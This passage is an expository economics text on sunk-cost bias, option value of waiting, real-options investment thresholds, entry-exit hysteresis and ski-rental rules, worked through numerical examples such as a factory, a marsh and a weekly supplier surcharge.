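An unbiased seller sells on day 2 and makes 10.1 after paying for one day. Selling tomorrow always looks slightly better to the optimistic seller, because it expects the penalty to be gone by then. It waits until day 5 and makes 8.4 − 4 = 4.4, which is 5.7 less than the unbiased seller makes.

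The biased seller can lose at most 6 over five days. If it refuses a price on day t that an unbiased seller would accept, that price beats waiting by less than the penalty, λc(t − 1), so the refusal costs at most that amount. Adding these limits over the days on which the seller has a choice gives a maximum loss of λc(T − 1)(T − 2)/2. This is quadratic in T, so doubling a long horizon roughly quadruples the maximum loss.

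The naive seller loses nothing, whatever the value of λ. It subtracts today's penalty both from the value of selling now and from the value of selling on any later day, so the penalty cancels and the seller makes the same choices as an unbiased one.

The sophisticated seller expects each day of waiting to cost c in fees and add λc to the penalty. It therefore behaves like an unbiased seller with a holding cost of (1 + λ)c, and tends to sell too early. Because its choices would be optimal at that higher cost, it loses at most λc on average per day that it sells early. It can sell at most T − 1 days early, so it loses at most λc(T − 1), a bound that is linear in T.

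These are worst cases. Kawase and Nakayoshi also calculate a more ordinary case, with twelve days, c = 1, λ = 1, and prices equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 8.

| Seller | Lowest price accepted on day 1 | On day 6 | On day 11 | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased or naive | 4.00 | 3.98 | 3.00 | 5.00 |
| Sophisticated | 2.34 | 2.34 | 2.00 | 4.76 |
| Optimistic | 4.00 | 8.98 | 13.00 | 3.12 |

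From day 6 until the last day, the optimistic seller holds out for more than anyone will offer. About one time in five, it reaches day 6 without selling, then pays 11 in holding costs before selling for 4 on average. A higher parking fee can help this seller. If there were no final day, it would have the same one-in-five chance of never selling and paying the fee of 1 forever, but with a fee of 4 it would sell on the first day. A higher fee gives a sophisticated seller, which already tends to sell too early, a reason to sell even earlier.

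The naive seller isn't harmed because it doesn't think it can avoid the penalty. The optimistic seller thinks the penalty will be gone tomorrow, and in Kleinberg and colleagues' model an agent can avoid it by finishing. If the penalty of 4 in the first example remained after the agent finished, the agent would compare −7 for finishing with −4 for stopping, and would stop.

The two papers also differ in what a sophisticated agent maximises, since Kawase and Nakayoshi's agent subtracts future penalties from its profit and the earlier model's agent counts only money. Suppose again that c = 1 and λ = 1, and that the price is 0 on day 1 and rises by 2 a day to just under 8 on day 5. Waiting until day 5 would bring a profit of nearly 4, but Kawase and Nakayoshi's sophisticated seller also subtracts a penalty of 4, which leaves slightly less than 0, so it sells on day 1 for 0. A seller that predicted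 its later choices but counted only money would wait. If the penalty is a real unpleasant feeling, however, it may be worth giving up some profit to avoid it.

### When the bias keeps an agent from starting

A sunk-cost bias can make an agent that foresees its own behaviour refuse to start or sell too early, although people usually picture the bias as a refusal to stop. Eyster's *Rationalizing the Past* (2002) found a similar pattern with a different account of the bias, in which people act to make their earlier choices look right. In his model, job seekers who don't foresee this tendency search too long after bad early offers, while those who foresee it accept lower wages than they otherwise would.

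An experimenter who measures only persistence will therefore miss the harm to sophisticated agents, which may never begin the project. An agent might also decline because it expects little from the project. The experimenter can distinguish these reasons by offering a binding agreement to stop if the second step costs 15. The sophisticated agent in the first example should pay up to 1 for this agreement, because it makes the project worth starting. An unbiased agent doesn't need the agreement. The naive agent would gain 1.5 from it but sees no reason to pay.

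Augenblick (2016), in *The Sunk-Cost Fallacy in Penny Auctions*, gives some evidence on whether people foresee the bias. In these online auctions, each bid costs a non-refundable fee, typically 75 cents, and the last bidder wins the right to buy the item. Across 166,000 auctions, the auctioneer's average profit margin was over 50%, and late in an auction a 75-cent bid returned only 18 to 24 cents on average. Augenblick's model assumes that bidders don't foresee their bias, because otherwise they would want compensation for starting and the auctioneer would make no profit. But people who stayed away for fear of bidding too long would not appear in the bidding records, so the data can't show how common they are. Howard, Sehl and colleagues (2024), in *Sunk cost predictions as theory of mind*, note that people often predict the bias in themselves and others, though mostly in hypothetical situations.

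An agent may also know about its bias but underestimate it. If the agent in the first example believes its λ is 0.5 when it is 1, it expects to stop when the second step costs 15. So it starts, and loses 0.5 on average, as the naive agent does. *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* (2016) has a similar result for present bias, the tendency to give immediate costs too much weight. Agents that underestimate their present bias can do as badly as agents that are unaware of it.

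In both models, the agent knows all the relevant probabilities and λ never changes. Keeping λ fixed may exaggerate the harm to agents that learn. Augenblick found that the effect of sunk costs shrank as bidders gained experience and nearly disappeared among the most experienced.

The models also give the agent only one bias, and a second bias can change whether the first is harmful. Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan (2017), in *Planning with Multiple Biases*, give a numerical version of a case like the gym membership in the previous section. A yoga class takes effort worth 10 and brings a benefit of 19. A basic membership costs 1, plus 2 for the class, and a deluxe membership costs 4 with the class included. The agent's present bias doubles any immediate cost, so the effort will feel like 20 at class time. A sophisticated agent with only this bias knows that it wouldn't go, so it buys neither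 membership and gets 0. If it also has a sunk-cost bias with λ = ½, it buys the deluxe membership. Going will then feel like losing 1, but wasting the membership would feel like losing 2, so it goes and gains 19 − 4 − 10 = 5. Removing only the sunk-cost bias would therefore reduce this agent's gain from 5 to 0.

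## Irreversible choices and the value of waiting

An agent can ignore past spending, predict its own later choices correctly, and still commit too early. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and the economist Claude Henry, working independently the same year, explained how this happens by considering whether to develop wild land that nobody can restore afterwards.

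Suppose a government can drain a marsh this year or leave it alone. Draining it now brings in 10 this year and 100 over all later years, while draining it next year brings in only the 100. If left undrained, the marsh brings in nothing this year, and its later value is equally likely to be 180 or 0. Biologists will find out which in the coming months. A government that considers only averages will drain now, because that is worth 110, compared with 100 for draining next year and 90 for never draining. But if it waits for the biologists, it can keep the marsh if it turns out to be worth 180 and drain it if not. That plan is worth ½ × 180 + ½ × 100 = 140, which is more than the 110 from draining now. An irreversible choice is therefore worth making now only if it is better than waiting to learn more, as well as better than never acting.

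Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the general formula. If D is the later value of the drained land and M is the later value of the marsh, the option value is

E[max(D, M)] − max(D, E[M])

where E stands for the average over what the agent might learn. In the example this is 140 − 100 = 40. It can never be negative, because an agent that receives news can always ignore it and do what it would have done anyway. The formula also doesn't assume any dislike of risk.

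Larry Epstein showed in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (1980) that an agent expecting better information should sometimes keep fewer options open. Suppose a farmer can use stored water now, for a gain of 1 per unit, or save it for next year. Next year one of her two fields will need 10 units, or it will lose a crop worth 100, and she must water before she can see which field it is. Without a forecast, she should save 20 units, 10 for each field. If she expects a reliable forecast before she has to water, she needs to save only 10, so she should use 10 more units this year, even though she can't get them back.

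Once the government has drained the marsh, it has nothing left to decide, so news can't help it. But the farmer still has a decision to make after using some of her water, and the forecast helps her most when she has little left. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, similarly finds that some conclusions about all-or-nothing development need changing when the developer can choose how much land to develop.

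### A factory worth building, but not yet

The best-known example of option value in business comes from Dixit and Pindyck's textbook *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). Siddiqui works through it in *TIØ 1* (2011). A factory costs 1,600 and makes one widget a year forever, with no running costs. A widget sells for 200 now. Next year the price will change to 300 or 100, with equal probability, and stay there. The interest rate is 10%.

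If the firm builds now, it sells one widget at once and expects an average price of 200 in every later year, so the investment is worth

−1,600 + 200 + 200/0.1 = 600

If it waits a year and builds only if the price rises, the plan is worth

½ × (−1,600/1.1 + 300/0.1) ≈ 773

Building now is profitable, but it is a premature commitment with a regret of about 173. The gain from waiting has three parts.

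| Effect of waiting a year | Change in value (rounded) |
|---|---|
| The firm loses this year's sale | −200 |
| It pays the 1,600 a year later | +145 |
| It doesn't build if the price falls to 100 | +227 |
| Total | +173 |

The last gain arises because a factory would be worth only 1,100 next year if the price fell. There is a one-half chance of that, and the firm would then save 500 by not building. If the firm could return the factory next year for a full refund, it could avoid that loss without waiting. Building now would then be worth 827, and the firm should do it.

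Hedging doesn't remove the reason to wait. The firm could build now and sell 11 widgets on the futures market, so that if the price fell, its gain on the futures would equal its loss on the factory. Its profit would then be certain, but still 600. The firm would do better to wait even if it didn't mind risk.

With these prices, the firm should build immediately only if the factory costs less than about 1,283. If the cost stays at 1,600 and the price will rise or fall by half next year, the firm should build immediately only if today's price is above 249. A firm that asked only whether the factory would pay for itself would build at any price above about 145. If the price could rise or fall by half again the year after, the threshold would rise from 249 to 301. Uncertainty about costs can also make waiting worthwhile. If the price were sure to stay at 200 but the factory was equally likely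 to cost 2,400 or 800 next year, waiting would be worth 636, compared with 600 for building now.

Fisher argues that Dixit and Pindyck's option value is equivalent to Arrow and Fisher's, but the two can give different numbers. The 173 is the difference between waiting and building now. Arrow and Fisher's measure is the difference between waiting with news and waiting without it. A firm that waited and then built regardless of the price would get 545, so by their measure the option value is about 227. The two measures agree if waiting would be at least as good as acting now even without news. The 173 is more useful for deciding whether to build because it already allows for the cost of waiting.

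### Why only the bad news counts

Suppose the good price next year is 400 instead of 300. Building now is then worth 1,100 and waiting is worth 1,273. Both values have risen by 500, because a firm that waits will build if the price rises and collect the higher price from then on, so the difference is still 173. Now suppose the good price is still 300 but the bad price is 50 instead of 100. Building now is then worth only 350, while waiting is still worth 773 because a firm that waits won't build at the low price, so the gain from waiting grows to 423.

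Ben Bernanke called this the bad news principle in 1983. If the price will rise with probability q and otherwise fall by a proportion d, the lowest price at which the firm should build immediately is

P* = (I/11) × [0.1 + (1 − q)] / [0.1 + (1 − q)(1 − d)]

where I is the cost of the factory and the interest rate is again 10%. The size of the possible rise does not appear in the formula. If a fall would take away half the price, P* is 249, and if it would take away three quarters, P* is 388. The probability of bad news matters too. In the original example, the chance of a rise would have to be more than 88% before the firm should build at once.

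The principle assumes that an agent that waits can still collect the good outcome later. If the high price lasted only a few months, or a competitor met the demand first, the firm would lose some of the profit by waiting, so the size of that profit would also affect whether it should wait.

### How far the value should exceed the cost

In *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, McDonald and Siegel (1982) study a project whose value V keeps changing at random. V grows at an average rate α, and its proportional changes have a variance of σ² a year. A firm can pay a fixed cost I at any time to receive the project, and it discounts the future at a rate ρ, which must be greater than α.

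Suppose the firm decides to invest as soon as V reaches some higher level C. The value of this plan today is

(C − I) × (V/C)^β

The first factor is the profit when the firm invests. The second is the average discount for the time V takes to reach C, counting the cases where it never does as zero. The exponent β is the positive solution of

½σ²β(β − 1) + αβ − ρ = 0

A higher C gives the firm a larger profit, but later and less often. The plan is worth most when

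C = β/(β − 1) × I

If average growth is zero, the interest rate is 4% and the standard deviation is 20% a year, then σ² is 0.04 and the equation becomes β(β − 1) = 2. This gives β = 2, so the firm should wait until the project is worth twice its cost. This is not an extreme case, since McDonald and Siegel give 20% as the standard deviation of the stock market's annual return.

Suppose the project costs 100 and is worth 150 today. Investing now would earn the firm 50, but waiting until the value reaches 200 is worth 100 × (150/200)² = 56.25. If the project is worth only 100 today, investing now would earn nothing, but the opportunity to invest later is worth 25. Half the time, a project that starts at 100 never reaches 200 and the firm never invests. Waiting for 150 or 300 instead would be worth about 22, so the firm loses little if it misses the best threshold of 200.

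Greater uncertainty makes the opportunity to invest more valuable, but it also raises the threshold for investing, so the firm invests less. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* applies this to oil companies in the mid-1980s, when oil prices had fallen and become harder to predict. The companies paid more than ever for land with oil under it but spent less on developing it.

The threshold is much lower if the project tends to lose value. With an interest rate of 2% and a variance of 0.02, the threshold is again twice the cost if the project's value doesn't grow on average, about 1.2 times the cost if it falls by an average of 5% a year, and 1.04 times if it falls by 25%.

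### What waiting can cost

Waiting can be worthwhile even if there is nothing to learn. In *Why wait?*, Tannira and Bettencourt (2026) give a simple rule for this case, that an agent should wait as long as the reward's growth rate exceeds the discount rate. If a reward starts at zero and grows by the same amount every year, an agent that discounts at 5% a year should collect it after 20 years, when its growth rate has fallen to 5%. Under uncertainty, the calculation also includes the value of information and possibly the risk that the opportunity will disappear.

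A competitor may create that risk. In McDonald and Siegel's model, a constant chance that the project suddenly becomes worthless has the same effect as a higher discount rate. In the example with a 4% interest rate, a 10% annual chance of this lowers the threshold from 2 to about 1.46 times the cost. In the factory example, the firm should build now if the chance that a competitor will take the whole market within the year is more than about 22%, assuming that building first would keep the competitor out. If the opportunity is certain to be gone next year, for example because a patent is about to expire, the firm should build as long as the factory is worth more than it costs.

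McDonald and Siegel introduce their model with the example of a canal through the Everglades. Building it would destroy the ecology, but the government could reverse a decision to put off building. In other cases, waiting can also do permanent damage. The OECD notes in its discussion of cost-benefit analysis that a policy's benefits and costs may both be irreversible.

Suppose there is an even chance that an old fuel tank is leaking, and an inspection in a year will show whether it is. Replacing the tank costs 40, which the owner can't recover. If the tank is leaking, another year of leaks will do permanent damage of X to the groundwater. Ignoring interest, replacing it now costs 40, and waiting costs ½ × (40 + X) on average. The owner should wait only if X is less than 40. Waiting preserves the option of not buying a new tank, but it may give up the option of clean groundwater. An agent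 that always treats inaction as the reversible choice will get cases like this wrong.

Sometimes an agent has to act to get the information. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* describes another factory that makes one widget a year, with a widget price of 100 now and either 150 or 50 later. The firm can build it only this year, for 1,200, and would lose 100 on average. But it can pay 50 to find out beforehand whether the price will rise or fall. It should pay, because it can then build only if the price is going to rise, which makes the whole plan worth 150 on average. A firm that rejected the project because of its average loss would miss this gain. The product trial in the first section was worth running for the same reason.

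An agent may also be able to commit in stages. Siddiqui gives the example of a power company that needs another 100 megawatts of capacity each year. A coal plant large enough for two years' growth would cost $579 million to build and run, in present value. Two oil plants, built a year apart, would cost $611 million. But if the company builds one oil plant now and waits to see oil prices before choosing the second plant, its expected cost falls to $555 million. Starting with the smaller oil plant is therefore cheapest, even though oil would cost more than coal if the company had to fix its whole plan today.

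At some point, more information is no longer worth the wait. Wang, Vladimirsky and Bizyaeva (2026), in *Optimality of delayed reward attainment under uncertainty*, study a choice between a known reward and an uncertain one that the agent can observe repeatedly, with random errors. They find that delay is often optimal if the two rewards are hard to tell apart and waiting is cheap. After j observations, the next one can improve the expected reward by at most

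σ / √(2πj(j + 1))

where σ is now the standard deviation of the error in each observation. If σ is 100, the second observation is worth at most 28 and the eleventh at most 3.8. If each observation costs 5 in delay, and collecting the chosen reward costs nothing, no observation after the eighth can be worth waiting for. An agent that keeps checking after that is losing money, however uncertain it still feels.

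### Two trigger prices

So far the agent has only had to decide when to enter. In 1989, Dixit analysed a firm that can also leave the market and come back. The firm pays a cost k each time it enters and a cost l each time it leaves. While it is in the market, it makes one unit a year at a running cost w and sells it at a price that moves at random, like V in the last model.

If the price never changed, the firm should enter whenever the price covered the running cost plus interest on the entry cost. Suppose the running cost is 10, the entry cost is 50, leaving is free and the interest rate is 4%. The firm should then enter at any price above 10 + 0.04 × 50 = 12, and leave at any price below 10. If the price is uncertain, the firm gives up an option with either decision. Once it enters, it can no longer avoid paying the 50 if the price falls. If it leaves, it must pay another 50 to return.

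With no average growth and a standard deviation of 20% a year, the solution has a simple form. At a price P, a firm outside the market is worth BP², which is the value of its option to enter. A firm in the market is worth

A/P + P/0.04 − 10/0.04

The last two terms are what the firm would be worth if it had to produce forever, and A/P is the value of being able to leave. Let H be the price at which the firm should enter and L the price at which it should leave. At H, being in the market must be worth 50 more than being outside, and at L the two must be worth the same. For H and L to be the best triggers, the two values must also have the same slope with respect to price at each trigger. Solving these four conditions gives H = 19.5, L = 6.5, A = 731.25 and B ≈ 0.592.

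| Price | Value of a firm in the market | Value of a firm outside | Best choice if in | Best choice if outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.5 | 25.0 | 25.0 | Leave | Stay out |
| 8 | 41.4 | 37.9 | Stay | Stay out |
| 12 | 110.9 | 85.2 | Stay | Stay out |
| 19.5 | 275.0 | 225.0 | Stay | Enter |

A firm should stay in the market if it is already in, and stay out if it is out, while the price is between the two triggers. This range is the band of inaction. Suppose the price starts at 12, rises to 20 and falls back to 12. A firm that was initially outside will enter during the rise and remain after it. This dependence on past prices is hysteresis, and it occurs even though the firm has made the best choice at every point. If the price falls further, to 8, the firm loses 2 a year but should still stay, because it is worth 3.5 more in the market than outside.

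This firm stays because it would have to pay 50 to return. The 50 it has already paid has no effect on its decision, so it isn't honouring a sunk cost. If a government refunded the original entry cost but still charged 50 for re-entry, the firm should leave at the same price as before. If the government made re-entry free, the firm should leave as soon as the price fell below 10. To distinguish optimal hysteresis from a sunk-cost bias, an experimenter can therefore vary the past and future entry costs separately.

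The band is wide even if the entry cost is small. With an entry cost of 1, equal to about five weeks' running costs, the firm should enter at about 11.6 and leave at about 8.7. The band is wider if the firm cannot re-enter after leaving. Zhang (2015), in *Entry-exit decisions with implementation delay under uncertainty*, gives formulas for a firm that can enter once and leave once. With the original entry cost of 50, they imply that the firm should enter at about 20.3 and leave only when the price falls to 5. Waiting is useful because it leaves the decision open, and Zhang also shows that a firm cannot gain from a longer lag between making a decision and carrying it out.

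Some real cases look like this. Dixit observes that firms often don't invest until the price is well above long-run average cost, which is 12 in the example. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* mentions copper mines that opened in the 1970s, when prices were high, and kept running in the mid-1980s, when the inflation-adjusted price of copper was at its lowest since the Great Depression. Closing a mine has costs too, since an idle mine may flood or cave in, and reopening it is expensive. Similarly, foreign firms that entered the American market while the dollar was strong had reason to stay after it weakened, which helps to explain why the US trade deficit persisted. *Perishable Investment and Hysteresis in Capital Formation* applies the same reasoning to advertising and dealerships, which quickly become worthless if a firm stops using them. A firm that leaves the market will have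 to pay for them again if it returns.

These cases show that persistence can be optimal, but a mine manager with a sunk-cost bias would also have kept the mine open. To tell whether keeping it open was optimal, one would have to estimate the cost of reopening, the interest rate and the uncertainty of the price, then check whether the price had fallen below the trigger for closing. In the example, a firm loses money at a price of either 8 or 5, but is right to stay at 8 and not at 5.

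The same caution applies to equipment that a firm buys in an emergency. *Optimal automation under overdispersed discrete risk* (Cha, Han and colleagues, 2026) models automation under risks that arrive in clusters. In the model, firms that automate during a crisis need not fully reverse the change when conditions return to normal. The firm in the purchasing example from the first section might therefore be right to keep using its new equipment after the surcharge ends. That wouldn't show that it was right to buy the equipment, because an agent can commit too early and still do best by keeping what it bought.

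Leaving early is not proof that an agent has panicked, either. Weeds (1999), in *'Reverse Hysteresis'*, models a firm doing research with unpredictable results. The firm should sometimes abandon the research while its expected profits are still positive, earlier than it would under the simple rule for leaving.

### When prices return to normal

In the factory and entry examples, today's price is the best forecast of every later price. That may be a poor assumption for a commodity such as copper or coffee, because a high price encourages new production and a low one discourages it. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* shows how to replace it with a price that tends to return to a normal level P̄:

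dP/P = λ(P̄ − P)dt + σdz

The first term pulls the price towards P̄, more strongly when λ is larger, and the second adds random shocks. The trigger prices then usually have no simple formula and have to be found numerically. But a case without further shocks still shows how much the answer can change.

Suppose the firm in the entry example knows that the normal price is 11 and that any gap between the actual and normal prices halves each year. If the price is 20 now, it will be 15.5 next year and 13.25 the year after. Discounted at 4%, the firm's profits from entering now are worth about 43, less than the entry cost of 50, so it should stay out. If the price is 6 now, a firm already in the market will lose money for three years and then make a profit, and it should stay because staying is worth about 16. In Dixit's model, where the price has no normal level, the firm should enter at 20 and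 leave at 6.

An agent therefore has less reason to enter or leave in response to the current price if that price returns to a normal level. The agent also gains less by waiting to see whether bad news arrives, because the price is sure to recover from it, whereas bad news may be permanent when the price has no normal level.

A temporary high price can be a reason to hurry. Suppose a widget sells for 200, the normal price is 110, half the gap closes each year and the interest rate is again 10%. A factory is worth 1,375 if the firm builds it today but only about 1,293 if it builds next year. If the factory costs 1,350, the firm should build now or not at all, because the few good years at the start provide all of the profit. If it costs 1,600, the firm should not build, although the factory would be worth 2,200 if the price stayed at 200 forever. The firm in this example knows how quickly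 the price will return to normal, but an agent in the middle of a shock usually has to estimate it.

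## Acting during a shock of unknown length

The purchasing agent in the first section has to decide during such a shock. Suppose the surcharge is 10 a week. The equipment costs 60, paid in instalments that the firm cannot cancel, and after getting it the firm never pays the surcharge again. The agent thinks the shock is equally likely to be brief or persistent. Each week's surcharge has a 0.5 chance of being the last if the shock is brief and a 0.05 chance if it is persistent. Once the surcharge ends, it doesn't come back, and the agent ignores interest.

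A brief shock lasts two weeks on average and a persistent one lasts 20. An agent that never signs pays the surcharge for 11 weeks on average, a total of 110, while signing at once costs 60. The agent can also pay the surcharge for a while and sign only if it is still in place.

| Plan | Average spent on surcharges | Average spent on equipment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign at once | 0 | 60 | 60 |
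| Wait one week, then sign if it continues | 10 | 43.5 | 53.5 |
| Wait two weeks | 17.3 | 34.6 | 51.8 |
| Wait three weeks | 23.0 | 29.5 | 52.5 |
| Wait four weeks | 27.9 | 26.3 | 54.2 |
| Never sign | 110 | 0 | 110 |

The chance that the surcharge continues after the first week is ½ × 0.5 + ½ × 0.95 = 0.725, so the second plan costs 10 + 0.725 × 60 = 53.5. The chance that it continues after the second week is ½ × 0.5² + ½ × 0.95², or about 0.576, so the third plan costs 10 + 7.25 + 0.576 × 60 ≈ 51.8. Waiting two weeks is best. Signing at once is a premature commitment with a regret of 8.2, and never signing has a regret of 58.2. Waiting one week more or one week less than the best plan adds less than 2 to the cost.

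Kim and Fan (2026), in *Robust and Consistent Ski Rental with Distributional Advice*, give the general formula. If a shock lasts d weeks with probability p(d), and the equipment costs as much as b surcharges, then signing in week t costs on average

f(t) = Σ p(d) · d (for d < t) + Σ p(d) · (t − 1 + b) (for d ≥ t)

measured in surcharges. Their own example has a price of 3, an 80% chance that the need lasts one day and a 20% chance that it lasts five. An agent that knows only the average of 1.8 days has no reason to buy, and pays 1.8. An agent that knows the probabilities pays for one day and buys on the second, which costs 1.6 on average. A single best guess of the duration cannot lead to this plan, because the plan depends on the agent learning which of the two cases it is in.

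### Why two weeks is long enough

By Bayes' rule, each week that the surcharge continues multiplies the odds that it is persistent by 0.95/0.5 = 1.9. The odds start at 1 to 1 and reach 3.61 to 1 after two weeks, a probability of 78%. As the agent becomes more confident that the shock is persistent, it has less reason to expect the next surcharge to be the last.

| Weeks so far | Probability that the shock is persistent | Chance that the next surcharge is the last | Average saving on equipment from waiting another week | Best choice |
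|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 27.5% | 16.5 | Wait |
| 1 | 66% | 20.5% | 12.3 | Wait |
| 2 | 78% | 14.8% | 8.9 | Sign |
| 3 | 87% | 10.7% | 6.4 | Sign |

Waiting another week costs 10. In the first two weeks, the agent expects to save more than that by waiting, because it may not need the equipment at all. After two weeks, it expects to save only 8.9. The chance that it won't need the equipment keeps falling from then on, so a longer wait would be no better. The agent should sign once it is more than about 74% sure that the shock is persistent.

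*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1980) gives the rule behind this comparison. An investor should commit when waiting another period costs more than the expected loss from committing, which is the chance that the commitment proves to be a mistake times the average size of that mistake. In the third week of the surcharge, the chance of a mistake is 14.8% and the mistake would cost 60, so the expected loss is about 8.9. Waiting costs 10, so committing is the better choice.

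In the third week, the bill is the same as in the first and nothing new has happened, but the agent signs because the surcharge is still there. In about one case in seven, the surcharge would have ended after one more week, but the regret of signing is still zero.

The agent has now paid 20 in surcharges, but only the two weeks that have passed should affect its choice. If the supplier had waived both surcharges because of an old promise, and the shortage had plainly lasted two weeks, the agent should still sign. An agent that joined the firm that morning and believed the surcharge was new should wait. An experimenter can therefore add a second comparison to the earlier test for sunk-cost bias, keeping the amount paid the same and changing the age of the shock, which should affect the choice.

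The agent might do better by asking someone whether the shock is brief or persistent. If it knew the shock was brief, it would never sign and would pay 20 on average. If it knew the shock was persistent, it would sign at once and pay 60. The average of the two is 40, so reliable advice would be worth up to 11.8. The supplier is a poor source because it has a reason to call any surcharge temporary.

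An agent can update its probabilities correctly and still sign too early. *Learning-Augmented Ski Rental with Discrete Distributions* (Kang, Park and Fan, 2025) proposes that an agent revise its forecast every period and buy as soon as the expected remaining rent at least equals the price. In the surcharge case, the expected remaining rent is 110 at the start, so an agent following this rule signs at once and loses 8.2. The rule compares signing now with never signing and leaves out the option of signing later.

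Kang and colleagues write that their rule minimises expected cost. That is true if a shock becomes more likely to end the longer it lasts, as it does under the bell-shaped forecasts they test. The case for buying then only weakens with time, so an agent that should buy at all should buy immediately. With a surcharge of unknown kind, the case for buying gets stronger every week, so the rule does not minimise expected cost.

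Bernanke works through a larger version of the same problem, in which energy exporters form a cartel and nobody knows how long it will last. Investors in an importing country can build energy-intensive machines, which are best if the cartel collapses, or energy-saving machines, which are best if it survives, but they cannot convert one kind into the other. The longer the cartel lasts, the more they expect it to survive.

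Suppose the cartel has an even chance of surviving the next period, and investors value output one period later at 90% of output now. They should then build nothing if energy-saving machines would produce less than 82% as much as energy-using ones without the cartel, and energy-using machines would produce less than 82% as much as energy-saving ones while it lasts. Waiting is better even though every machine would earn something and idle money earns nothing. If the cartel survives long enough, everyone builds energy-saving machines at about the same time. An observer would see investment slump and then surge, and could mistake this for panic followed by herding, although each investor had followed the best policy throughout.

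### When a fast response is right

Suppose the surcharge is 30 a week instead of 10. The agent's forecast doesn't change, but waiting a week now costs 30 and still saves only 16.5 on average, so the agent should sign at once for 60. If it waited two weeks for more evidence, it would pay 86.3 on average.

| Weekly surcharge | Best plan | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Never sign | 22 |
| 5 | Sign after four weeks | 40.3 |
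| 10 | Sign after two weeks | 51.8 |
| 15 | Sign after one week | 58.5 |
| 30 | Sign at once | 60 |

A fast, irreversible response is therefore not enough to show that an agent has over-reacted. At a surcharge of 30, the agent is right to sign even if it thinks it quite possible that the shock will end within days. It would also be right to sign if it wrongly felt 95% sure that the shock was persistent. That forecasting mistake would not change its decision at 30, but at a surcharge of 10 it would make the agent sign two weeks early. An experimenter who wants to detect over-reaction should ask the agent for its forecast as well as recording its action.

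When the agent should sign also depends on how likely it initially thinks the shock is to be persistent. With a surcharge of 10, it should sign at once if that starting probability is 80% and wait four weeks if it is 20%. Two agents with different experience of the supplier can therefore reasonably sign a month apart after seeing the same bills.

The terms of the contract can also change the best plan. Suppose the firm pays for the equipment in twelve weekly instalments of 5 and can return it at any time without owing the rest. The agent should then start at once, even if it is nearly certain that the shock is brief, because it pays 5 a week instead of 10 and can stop when the surcharge ends. This costs about 28 on average, compared with 51.8 for the best plan under a contract the firm can't cancel. An agent that looked only at the contract's total price of 60 might wait two weeks unnecessarily.

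Even when the firm can cancel, starting at once isn't always best. If it pays in two weekly instalments of 30, starting at once costs about 52 on average and waiting one week costs 49, because the first instalment is large enough to be worth avoiding.

### A rule for an agent without probabilities

An agent may have no basis for probabilities such as 0.5 and 0.05. Computer scientists study this situation as the ski rental problem, in which a skier can rent skis each day or buy them once, and doesn't know how many days of skiing are left. Without probabilities, the skier can't calculate an average cost to minimise, so the usual approach compares the cost of following a rule with the least the skier could have paid knowing the number of days in advance. In the surcharge case, the best choice in hindsight is to pay every surcharge if there are fewer than six, and otherwise to sign at once for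 60.

The break-even rule is to pay surcharges until one more would bring the total to the price of the equipment, and then sign. Here the agent pays five surcharges and signs in the sixth week. If the shock ends within five weeks, the agent has paid what it would have paid with hindsight. If the shock lasts longer, the agent pays 50 + 60 = 110, when signing at the start would have cost 60. It therefore never pays more than 11/6 (about 1.83) times the cost with hindsight. Kang and colleagues give the general ratio as (2b − 1)/b when the equipment costs as much as b surcharges, and this ratio approaches 2 as b grows.

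No other fixed waiting time has a better guarantee. However many surcharges it plans to pay before signing, the worst case is usually a shock that ends a week after the agent signs.

| Surcharges paid before signing | Cost if the shock would have ended a week later | Cost with hindsight | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 10 | 6 |
| 2 | 80 | 30 | 2.67 |
| 4 | 100 | 50 | 2 |
| 5 | 110 | 60 | 1.83 |
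| 6 | 120 | 60 | 2 |
| 10 | 160 | 60 | 2.67 |

The guarantee holds for a shock of any length, but an agent with reliable probabilities can do better on average without the rule. With the original probabilities, the break-even rule costs 56.5 on average, 4.6 more than waiting two weeks. Most of the loss comes from persistent shocks, for which the rule costs 91.7 on average and signing at once would cost 60. The rule also does not take new evidence into account. If the supplier wrote that the surcharge was permanent, an agent following the rule would still pay five times before signing. Waiting two weeks is cheaper on average but can cost 2.67 times as much as the best choice in hindsight.

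The agent can improve the guarantee by choosing its signing week at random. *Learning Robust Algorithms for Online Allocation Problems Using Adversarial Training* (2020) gives the best such rule a ratio of 1/(1 − (1 − 1/B)^B), where B is the price in rents. This is about 1.50 for a price of six and approaches 1.58 as the price rises. With a price of six, the probability of signing should be 10% for the first week and rise by a fifth each week, reaching 25% for the sixth.

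The 1.50 is an average over the random draws. If an agent draws the first week and the shock lasts only a week, it pays six times what it would have paid with hindsight. *Controlling tail risk in two-slope ski rental* (2025) describes algorithms that limit this danger by capping the probability of doing worse than a chosen ratio. A firm that faces hundreds of small surcharges can probably ignore such draws, but a firm that faces a single large surcharge may prefer the fixed rule.

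Kim and Fan offer a compromise for an agent that only partly trusts its forecast. The agent works out the best signing week from the forecast, then moves it, if necessary, into a range from λb to b/λ, where λ is a number between 0 and 1 that the agent chooses. Its cost is then at most 1 + 1/λ − 1/b times the cost with hindsight, however bad the forecast. For the surcharge with λ = ½, the agent may sign in any week from the third to the twelfth, and the limit is 2.83. This range allows the agent to follow the best plan under the original forecast, which is to sign in the third week. As λ approaches 1, the range shrinks to the sixth week and the limit falls to 11/6, as in the break-even rule. If the agent knew that the shock was persistent, λ = ½ would make it pay two unnecessary surcharges.

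How much protection is worth buying depends on how wrong the forecast might be. Kang and colleagues tested their rule with bell-shaped forecasts that had the wrong average, spread or shape. Its cost rose by 5.3% on average and by 18.7% in the worst case, which came from extreme errors in the forecast's average. This suggests that the rule can tolerate moderate errors in a forecast of roughly the right kind, but it is little evidence about an agent that has left out the persistent type altogether. Such an agent would keep paying forever, because its forecast always gives the next surcharge an even chance of being the last.

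### When every observation is partly noise

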